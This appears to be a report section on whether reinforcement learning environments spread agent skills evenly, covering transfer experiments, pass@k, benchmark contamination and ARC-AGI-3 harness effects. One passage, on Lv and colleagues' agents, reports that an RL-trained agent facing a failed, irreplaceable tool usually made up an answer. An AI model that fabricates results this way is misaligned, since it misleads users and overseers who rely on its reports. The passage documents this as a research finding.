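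Two later projects report gains in unfamiliar environments, though on a modest scale. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of related tasks and found that the model improved somewhat in two environments where it had not practised, one of them a simulated computer terminal. In *State2State* (2026), the model explored an environment and then practised returning to situations it had found, so nobody had to write the tasks. Results were "promising" in ALFWorld and the laboratory simulator with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

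### Changed interfaces and rules

Programs' commands and menus change often, so an agent that can use only one version of an interface soon becomes unreliable. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) give an extreme example in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. The agent AgentLM-7B scored 78.9 on WebShop with the original commands, "search" and "click", but 5.5 when these were renamed "find" and "press".

AgentLM learned by imitating recorded examples, which seems to produce especially rigid habits. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rigidity in ALFWorld. After the researchers changed the command "go to" to "navigate to", an agent trained by imitation kept typing "go to" despite repeated error messages.

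Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that reinforcement learning prepares a model for some changes to its tools better than imitation does. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by each method on small problems about places and calculations. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did better when the tools were renamed. It also followed a changed rule, such as a tool that had multiplied by 0.5 in training and now multiplied by 0.1. But both copies failed badly when tools had to be used in the opposite order, often keeping to the old order even though the instructions stated the new one.

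Tajdini and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning on one interface affects performance on others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,920 examples of choosing and using software tools.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 63.7% | 73.3% |
| Typing errors or distracting tools | 59.9% | 71.6% |
| A cheaper or faster tool added, and the user asks for it | 24.2% | 29.3% |
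| A cheaper or faster tool added, and the user states no preference | 17.7% | 20.9% |

The benefit of training carried over fully to requests with typing errors and to lists with distracting tools. It carried over only partly when a new tool was the better choice, because the model had learned to rely on the familiar name. Training improved the model on every test but made its performance more uneven, as the gap between accuracy on the original interface and average accuracy under the changes grew from 29.8 to 32.7 points.

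Training on varied interfaces improved accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Tajdini and colleagues trained a model on the same examples, but gave the tools neutral names such as "function_01", shuffled them and added a worse copy of each. The model averaged 54.2% accuracy under changes it had not practised, compared with 49.5% for a model given ordinary training and tested with the same neutral names. The comparison slightly favours the varied training, because only that model had seen neutral names before. Accuracy on the original task also rose, from 70.7% to 74.0%.

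### Transfer between subjects

An agent can handle a new subject more easily than a new order of steps. Lv and colleagues moved their agents from looking up addresses to registering medical patients, which changed the questions, tools and replies but kept the same sequence of steps. The agent trained by reinforcement learning still performed well.

Most research on transfer between subjects uses problems with a single written answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most that improved at mathematics improved little in other fields. But in controlled runs that used only mathematics problems, gains from reinforcement learning carried over to other subjects fairly well, while training models to imitate worked solutions often damaged their general abilities.

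Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on one subject improves its performance on others. Their dataset, Guru, has about 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and table reading. Training on other subjects readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, but performance in logic, simulation and table reading improved substantially only with training on the same subject. The results of Sancaktar and colleagues fit this pattern, since training on four kinds of programming problem improved their model's mathematics.

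Mathematics, code and science are also common in pretraining text, while the other three subjects are rarer. So practice in one subject may help another mainly by drawing out knowledge the model already gained in pretraining. If so, transfer would be least likely to help the work that most needs it.

### New skills or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often test this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@*k* with a large *k* shows whether it can solve them at all. For a problem with pass rate *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Since *p* is unknown, researchers usually sample *n* attempts from the model, count the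 *c* correct ones, and estimate pass@*k* as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

A hypothetical example shows how the two can diverge. Before training, a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves seven of them 90% of the time and never solves the other three.

| Attempts (*k*) | pass@*k* before training | pass@*k* after training |
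|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 70% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but it has also put three problems out of reach.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the pretrained models they started from caught up when given enough attempts, and often solved more problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes good solutions more likely but adds few that the pretrained model could not already produce.

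A high pass@*k* can partly reflect luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading some of the reasoning behind correct answers. They also found the pattern in programming, where a random guess almost never passes the tests.

In the main reply, *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. They trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where its starting model had failed however many attempts it made. The improvements were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, though, the trained model could solve no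 more problems than the starting model, or fewer, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

The dispute has continued. Xi and colleagues cite later studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed a model's range of behavior and reduced the set of problems it could solve. Training on varied environments may counteract some of this narrowing, since Sancaktar and colleagues' mix of four environments improved results when the model had ten attempts at a problem, though not when it had only one.

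If reinforcement learning only improves skills a model already has, developers can't use it to fix uneven capability where pretraining left a skill missing entirely. They would need to do more pretraining, or give the model examples to imitate, before training in an environment could help.

In SciWorld, for example, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded about 3% of the time or less, and extensive reinforcement learning left it near zero. Liu, Guan and colleagues then had the model imitate expert demonstrations, which raised its success rate to 18.0%, and further reinforcement learning added another 20.2 points. Sometimes a smaller change is enough. The same model learned little from Sokoban when it saw the puzzle as a grid of symbols, but improved once the researchers gave it the coordinates of the walls and boxes.

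The distinction can also matter less in practice. A model that solves a tax problem once in a thousand attempts has the skill by the pass@*k* measure, but an accountant would say it can't do the work. If training in an environment raises its pass rate to 90%, the weakness is gone for users, whether or not the skill is new.

### Varying the rules as well as the tasks

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should vary the rules of environments, not only the tasks within them. It defines an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, how actions change the state, the observations the agent can receive, how the state determines those observations, and the feedback.

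They distinguish three ways of adding practice. In a simulated shop, trajectory scaling means recording more attempts at the same orders, task scaling means writing new orders, and environment scaling means changing how the shop works, for example by requiring a manager's approval for refunds. Two environments count as different only if an agent could detect the difference by acting in them, so rewriting the shop's software in another programming language would not create a new one.

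Zhang and colleagues expect agents trained in one environment to fail when the rules change. Xi and colleagues' results fit this, since training on easy purchases prepared a model very well for hard ones but barely prepared it for other environments. But those results don't show that training with varied rules would have worked better, and Zhang and colleagues report no transfer experiment of their own.

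Tajdini and colleagues came closest to testing this carryover directly. They kept the tasks the same but varied the interface during training, and the model then performed better under changes it had not been trained on. RLVE reports a similar result for puzzles, where training on 256 environments worked better than the same amount of training on one. But neither experiment varied the order in which a job's steps must be done, and Lv and colleagues saw the worst failures when that order changed.

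The definition is also too broad to help a builder decide what to vary. Adding a wall's colour to a description changes what the agent observes, so it technically creates a new environment, even though every action works as before. Some rules may not need varying, since Lv and colleagues' agent followed a new multiplier without having practised with changing ones. Zhang and colleagues accept that more tasks within one environment may be enough when an agent will always work in a stable setting, such as a single company's payroll program.

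Builders can also overlook a rule because it holds in every training task. Every problem in Lv and colleagues' training set had a solution. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the agent trained by reinforcement learning noticed the failure but usually made up an answer. For the version trained by imitation, adding examples of impossible tasks raised the rate of correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.2% but did not help with reversed steps.

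## Whether test scores can show that capability is evening out

Researchers who study transfer can test a model in environments held out from training, but people who use a finished model seldom know what it was trained on. They judge it by benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores companies publish with each release. Those scores have been rising in many subjects at once, but this may not show that capability is evening out, because several AI researchers suspect that developers model their training environments on the benchmarks. If so, the scores mainly reflect the tasks that developers chose for training, and weaknesses elsewhere go unnoticed.

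### Sutskever and Karpathy on training towards the tests

Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the start-up SSI, explained this suspicion in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was trying to explain why models do so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lags far behind. He gave the example of a programmer asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that one out, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

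Sutskever's explanation starts with pretraining, when developers did not have to choose their data because they used all of it. Reinforcement learning forces them to choose, because they could build an enormous variety of environments. From what he hears, every company has teams that keep adding new environments to the training mix. These teams want the model to score well when it is released, so they look at the evaluations and ask what training would help, though Sutskever thinks they do this inadvertently. His explanation also depends on models generalizing poorly, which means that training for the evaluations does little for other work.

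The argument depends heavily on that final step. If skills carried over freely, practice for a test would improve everything else too, and it would hardly matter where developers got their ideas. The transfer experiments give that step some support, since small models usually gained far more in the environment they practised in than in others.

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expects the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agrees. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and generate variations.

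The two students have similar contest results, so an employer can't tell from the results alone which one will do better at other work. The employer would also need to know how much each student had practiced, and AI companies rarely publish the equivalent information for their models. The comparison doesn't show that long practice harmed the first student, because the second may simply have had more talent. When Patel asked what the second student had done before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have the "it" factor.

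Sutskever offered all this as one possible explanation, and suggested as another that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The gap between scores and economic impact could also come from slow adoption, which would limit a model's impact even if its capability were perfectly uniform. ARC Prize (2025), an organisation that runs a series of reasoning tests, cites an OpenAI figure that only about 10% of ChatGPT's free users had ever tried its "thinking" mode. It expects existing technology to take another five to ten years to spread.

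Karpathy (2025) argues in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that benchmarks are "almost by construction verifiable environments", because they need tasks and a reliable way to score the answers, as reinforcement learning does. Without copying the test items, developers can build environments full of very similar tasks, or have a model generate similar examples to imitate, and the trained model then becomes strong in that small area. Karpathy calls this growing "jaggies" to cover the benchmarks, and says that he lost trust in benchmarks in 2025.

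Karpathy's explanation, unlike Sutskever's, does not depend on a team wanting good publicity. Even a team that ignored publicity would find it easiest to build environments for work that somebody already knows how to grade, and benchmarks consist of such work.

### An invented test of ten kinds of work

A benchmark score can be very misleading. Suppose a model passes 40% of the tasks in each of 100 kinds of work, and a benchmark covers ten of these kinds. The developer builds environments for the same ten, using new tasks, and the model's pass rate on those kinds rises to 90%. A little of the skill carries over, so its pass rate on the other 90 kinds rises to 45%.

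| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 40% | 90% |
| Mean over all 100 kinds | 40% | 49.5% |
| Standard deviation across the ten kinds tested | 0 points | 0 points |
| Standard deviation across all 100 kinds | 0 points | 13.5 points |

The benchmark score rises by 50 points, while the true mean rises by only 9.5, to (10 × 90 + 90 × 45) / 100 = 49.5. After training, ten kinds are 40.5 points above the mean and ninety are 4.5 points below it, so the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 40.5² + 0.9 × 4.5²) = 13.5 points. Someone who saw only the benchmark's equally high scores on all ten kinds would conclude that the model was as even as before.

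Nobody cheated in this example, and the benchmark score accurately measures the ten kinds it covers. But those ten are not a fair sample of the hundred after the developer has trained on them. A second benchmark of ten kinds chosen at random would give a much better estimate of the average, since its score would average about 49.5% over repeated draws. However, there is about a 33% chance that it would include none of the ten practised kinds, in which case every score would be 45% and the benchmark would not show the unevenness.

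The model also got better at every kind of work, and its lowest score rose from 40% to 45%, so the larger spread is not necessarily bad for users. But the spread means they can't use the benchmark to predict how the model will do on work the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Training sets with the names of benchmarks

Vendors openly sell training material aimed at particular tests. Scale AI's *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today* is a catalogue of tasks and environments that developers can license. One coding set has the same name as Terminal Bench, a well-known benchmark of command-line work, and others are called SWE Atlas and Tau 3. Another set covers freelance work in areas such as animation and game development. Scale AI advertises it for "hillclimbing Scale's RLI", which means steadily raising a model's score on a benchmark that Scale AI runs.

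Scale AI says it keeps its training data separate from benchmark test sets. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't make the test a fair sample of other work. The developer in the invented example also used entirely new tasks, and the benchmark still overstated the model's progress by about 40 points.

The catalogue is good evidence that vendors expect developers to train towards benchmarks. It doesn't show which developers bought these sets or how much their scores rose as a result. Scale AI also says it designs each set around a specific weakness of current models, and it may use a benchmark's name as shorthand for a weakness the benchmark exposed. In that case, the same set both fills a gap and prepares a model for a test.

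OpenAI found more direct problems when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software that companies had long used to compare coding models. The audit, which The Decoder reported in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct repairs. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

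These two faults make each other worse. A model that understands a bug may write a good repair and still fail a flawed test, while one that has seen the original programmer's repair can reproduce the exact form the test requires. So once the fair problems are mostly solved, a higher score may reflect better memory as much as better programming. However, the model could have memorized the repairs from pretraining text, since they come from public code, so the audit doesn't show that anyone built environments to imitate the benchmark.

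Private test items don't fully solve the problem either. In ARC Prize's first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize scores models on private puzzles, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Yet in late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or its colours. The model matched these numbers to the right ARC colours, which strongly suggests its training included a lot of ARC material.

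ARC Prize concluded that models can overfit even a private test if it closely resembles public examples. It could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose, or how much the overfitting had raised scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on that year's competition, describes the reasoning of leading models as still "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that models reasoned well in areas their training had covered thoroughly.

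### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, ARC Prize responded by releasing ARC-AGI-3, a new kind of test that consists of simple games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to find out what the cells represent, what its actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as people do.

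ARC-AGI-3 seemed well suited to finding weaknesses that other benchmarks missed, because its games were new and needed little knowledge. Models did badly at first, then improved very quickly on the games that ARC Prize keeps private.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score under ARC Prize's official or standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 9 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
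| July 24 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) credits that model with strong logical reasoning. The organisation's more detailed account of Astra, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, describes how the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of rules, written in a shorthand it invented as it played. The notes recorded where objects were, which controls moved them and what to do next. In a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

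This explains how Astra wins, but not how it learned to. A model might pick up the habit of writing down rules from years' worth of programming practice, which would be broad transfer. It might also pick up the habit from hundreds of environments built to resemble ARC-AGI-3, which would mean a developer had filled a gap. The model's notes on a new game could look the same in both cases.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible cause of Opus 5's jump. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have paid people to label good moves in similar games or rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement, and the timing is only circumstantial evidence of targeted training.

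The best check is Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its lead over the previous Opus was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thought this was consistent with training on a particular type of game, though these results can't show what Anthropic trained Opus 5 on.

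Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated setback. The previous Opus had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being much weaker overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. The two tests suggest that the model's skill improved most on games similar to the public ones and partly carried over to others, as skills did in the small controlled experiments. However, one private test of one model is weak evidence for this.

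### How much of the score comes from the setup

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 can't all be due to training, because some models improved a lot without further training. In ARC Prize's original setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to interpret the game again each turn. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model's score tripled when the company let it keep its reasoning and summarised old parts of the conversation instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize defended its approach by saying that a standard setup makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

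Zeng, Wang and colleagues built Schema, software that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the public games, and with Schema it scored 95.35%, with its weights unchanged. The higher score is the team's own figure and includes a second attempt, at a higher level of reasoning effort, on every game where the first scored below 80. Because the games are public, the team could also have tuned Schema to them. Even so, tuning would not help a model that could not write and use such programs.

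Astra's results also depend on the setup. ARC Prize tested the model with its Standard harness, software that connects any company's model to the games and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. ARC Prize also used a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's own features to condense long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
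|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The same model can therefore appear very weak or better than humans, depending on the software around it. A reader who saw only Astra's low-effort score on the Standard harness would conclude that it had a serious weakness in unfamiliar games, and might recommend more environments to fix it. With the Provider Adapter, the weakness disappears. This casts doubt on the premise that weak spots indicate missing environments, because a low score may only mean that the surrounding software makes the model forget.

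By November 2026, models from three companies had scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the listed scores can come from either harness, so they shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalization, but doesn't claim the model has general intelligence. The games are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal. A model that masters them has closed one conspicuous gap, but the games don't test whether it can manage an unclear project for a difficult client.

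### Whether rising scores reflect a common cause

Defenders of the benchmarks can point out that scores rise together on many tests. ARC Prize noted that the same kind of reasoning model produced the 2025 gains on ARC-AGI-2, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result at a world programming contest. It seems unlikely that a mere trick could raise scores on such different tests.

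A more recent example is Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. The gap between the coding and robotics scores shrank from 28.7 points to 5.0. The model reportedly improved even on robot-control tasks it had never been explicitly trained to do.

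If that is right, it is the kind of result supporters of broad transfer predict. But a model "never explicitly trained" on a skill may still have had a good deal of related practice, such as with other simulated robots or programs that control machines. Companies also choose which results to feature at a launch, and they have little reason to include a skill that stayed weak.

Scores in different areas could rise together for several reasons. Reinforcement learning in one area might improve the others, or the company might have built environments for all of them or pretrained a better base model. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, describes the apparent gains as an unknown mixture of general improvement, hidden contamination and training that does well only on a small set of fixed examples. A high correlation between benchmark scores doesn't show how much each contributed, because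 developers can target a dozen benchmarks as easily as one.

Scores on different tests don't always rise together, even when the same organisation made the tests. Many models in ARC Prize's results score well on ARC-AGI-2 but very poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
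| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small differ by about 2 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 70 on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the larger gap may come from the harness, and a small improvement in reasoning could make a large difference in a game where one misunderstanding ruins everything that follows. But a buyer who had seen only the ARC-AGI-2 scores would have thought the two models reasoned about equally well.

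The other defence of targeted training is that the skills it teaches are useful. A company that wants a model to repair software benefits from one that has practised repairing software, whether or not the practice makes the model's capabilities more even. Training for a benchmark that represents a job well also prepares the model for that job. ARC Prize considers work reliably automatable, without new science, wherever the model has enough knowledge of the field and a program can check the result. It sees the cost of collecting that knowledge and building the checks as the obstacle.

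Targeting one benchmark after another might eventually even out capability. Ning compares interactive games with coding, where each new benchmark exposed something the last had missed. Developers first mastered small exercises, then contest problems that changed often, and later built agents that do real programming.

Suppose the developer in the invented example keeps adding benchmarks and environments for ten more kinds of work at a time. Each round raises the kinds it covers to 90% and, if skills carry over, adds 5 points to every kind not yet covered.

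| Kinds practised | Mean with transfer | Spread with transfer | Spread without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 49.5% | 13.5 points | 15 points |
| 20 | 58% | 16 points | 20 points |
| 30 | 65.5% | 16 points | 22.9 points |
| 50 | 77.5% | 12.5 points | 25 points |
| 80 | 88% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 90% | 0 points | 0 points |

As the developer covers more of the work, unevenness first grows and then shrinks. With transfer, it peaks at about a quarter coverage. Without transfer, it peaks at half, and it is still higher at 80% coverage than at 10%. Sutskever and Karpathy could therefore be right that targeted training has made models more uneven so far, even if adding more environments would eventually even them out, as its supporters expect. The optimistic case relies on the last row, and full coverage may be out of reach.

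### Measuring evenness itself

No published study appears to have measured whether successive commercial models are becoming more evenly capable across a broad, fixed list of kinds of work. The nearest direct measurement is of Xi and colleagues' small model, which became more uneven after training in any one of five environments. That result is weak evidence about a large model trained in thousands of environments.

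The obvious measure is the standard deviation used above, with a weight for each kind of work:

*U* = √(Σ *wᵢ*(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²)

Here *sᵢ* is the model's score on one kind of work, *s̄* is its weighted average score, and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. The weights could reflect how many hours people spend on each kind of work. The result depends on who chooses them, because a model that is bad at tax returns will look much more uneven with an accountant's weights than with a programmer's.

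A harder problem is that scores on different benchmarks aren't on the same scale. Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and 4.8% on Surge AI's DAYJOB. Both involve office work, and much of the difference may come from DAYJOB's strict rule for passing. A measure of unevenness calculated from raw scores like these depends on how hard each test happens to be. The scores that Hindustan Times reports for three competing models show how much this can distort the result. In the last column, every model's AutomationBench score is 20 points higher than reported, as it might be if the tasks were easier.

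| Model | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | AutomationBench (business) | Terminal-Bench-Science (research) | Spread | Spread with an easier AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% | 74.6% | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% | 68.1% | 12.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% | 64.8% | 4.5 | 5.3 |

The research score is for Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with different safeguards. Gemini 4 Carbon's actual scores are by far the most even of the three. If the business tasks were easier, its scores would be the most uneven, even though none of the models had changed. The apparent evening out of Fable's coding and robotics scores also depends on how hard the tasks are.

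Comparing each score with people's scores on the same tasks would help. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions a person needs, and compares models' action counts with theirs. A researcher could do the same for tax returns, essays and clocks, then check whether a model was equally far above or below people in each. The choice of people would matter, since a model might be far better than the public at tax returns and far worse than accountants. Karpathy points out that human intelligence is jagged in its own way. A measure based on human performance treats the human pattern as the standard, which suits employers who want to give a model a person's job but is otherwise somewhat arbitrary.

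Chance also makes test scores uneven. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 40% in every kind of work, and a researcher tests it on 20 tasks of each kind. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points, √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20), almost as large as the real spread of 13.5 points in the invented example. With 100 tasks of each kind, the spread would fall to about 5 points. A researcher can estimate this effect and subtract it, but needs enough tasks for the estimate to be reliable.

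### Divergence between companies' models

If training mostly improves what it targets, models from companies with different targets should become less alike. Chetan Rane, who heads Scale AI's products for agents and environments, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that the company was seeing "a lot more divergence" than a year earlier. Some laboratories were concentrating on coding, others on business customers and others on consumers. Reinforcement learning had also grown from probably less than a quarter of Scale AI's training work to more than half in six months.

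Rane was also cautious about how well skills transfer. "There's proof that some amount of generalization happens," he said, "but there are fundamental limitations." He is well placed to know what developers order, but may not know how their models turn out. His employer also sells environments, and customers need more of them when skills transfer less. Kantrowitz gives no measurements to support either remark.

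Public rankings offer mixed evidence on whether capability is evening out. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, models rank differently depending on the type of work. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the standings for one week in October. GPT-6 Astra came second at building web pages, ninth at coding and outside the top ten overall. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first overall and in coding.

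Ranks exaggerate these differences. Astra's coding rating was 1542, only 2 points above the model in tenth place, so on the usual formula for such ratings voters would prefer each about half the time. At building web pages it was 112 points above tenth place, so voters would prefer its page about 66% of the time. That is a relative strength, but voters may also find it easier to compare finished web pages, which they can see, than pieces of code. In the overall ratings, the top ten were within 31 points of one another, and the leader would beat the tenth model only about 54% of the time. As far as ordinary users' votes can show, the leading models haven't grown very far apart.

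Researchers could test evenness better by drawing 100 kinds of work at random from a list of occupations and writing 100 new tasks for each after the developers had finished training their models. They would give every model the same setup and record how well people do on the tasks. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that environment builders quote, the 10,000 tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million, at most 2% of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year. The researchers would have to write new tasks for each round, because developers could start training towards the old ones once they saw them.

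## The objection that a general learner would not need prepared practice

A new employee who has never seen a company's accounting software usually learns it in a few weeks by using it and being corrected. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asks why AI companies pay for environments that teach models such things in advance. Sutskever complained that developers choose their environments with the tests in mind. Patel's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks a model that needs this much preparation lacks the ability that makes people useful at work.

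He presents the argument as a dilemma. If models will soon direct their own learning on the job, they can pick up Excel or a web browser as they use it, and training those skills beforehand is pointless. If they won't, they can't take over most jobs, because jobs depend on skills that differ between companies and even from one day to the next. In that case human-level AI is not near. So nobody should both expect human-level AI soon and be enthusiastic about training on ever more environments.

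The conclusion applies only to people who hold both beliefs, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 can favour environments without contradiction. But the second half of the argument also bears on uneven capability. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that they would have to train for the way this particular laboratory prepares its slides, then for its next small task, and then start again at the next laboratory. If he is right, there are nearly as many kinds of work to cover as there are workplaces, and developers will never finish filling the gaps one at a time.

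### If models will soon learn on the job

Even if a model could learn any skill in use, preparing it in advance might be cheaper. Patel accepts this reply for common tools such as browsers and terminals. Preparation is cheaper when the number of customers who need the skill, multiplied by the cost of teaching the model at each one, exceeds the cost of the environment. A faithful copy of a product like Slack costs about $300,000. If an employee would otherwise spend two hours teaching the model, at $50 an hour, the copy pays for itself at 3,000 customers, leaving out the cost of computing. At that price, an environment for one laboratory's slides would never pay for itself.

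Prepared practice might also produce a model that can learn on the job. In one version of this reply, environments will yield a superhuman AI researcher, and millions of copies of it will then work out how to learn efficiently. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on without success for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

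A more modest case for environments is harder to dismiss, and Patel himself makes it in a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He writes that training on checkable tasks is producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from setbacks. Such agents are competent enough to be given real work, and only then can they gather experience to learn from. On this account, environments are a stage on the way to learning in use, much as pretraining was a stage on the way to reinforcement learning. This is hard to reconcile with his calling them pointless a few months earlier.

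The direct test would be to train copies of a model on different numbers of environments, put each copy in an unfamiliar workplace, and compare how fast they improve over their first hundred tasks. The experiments on raising the number of environments mostly measured how well a model did at the start, so they don't settle whether training on more environments makes a model learn faster.

The dilemma also assumes that learning on the job will arrive either soon or never, whereas Patel expects it to arrive gradually. In the 2025 essay he predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning within a year or so, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. During those years models would learn some things on the job and still need prepared practice for others.

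### If they will not

Environments could still make money even if the second half of the dilemma is entirely correct. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue, even if models never learned on the job as people do. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the record up to then supported him. By his account, Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

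Much of their argument concerned programming. Amodei said that customers rarely complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel answered that a codebase is an unusually complete written record of what a newcomer needs to know, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as a concession, since it means the model learned what it needed by reading. Both points seem right, and they suggest that prepared skills will sell best where workplaces write things down.

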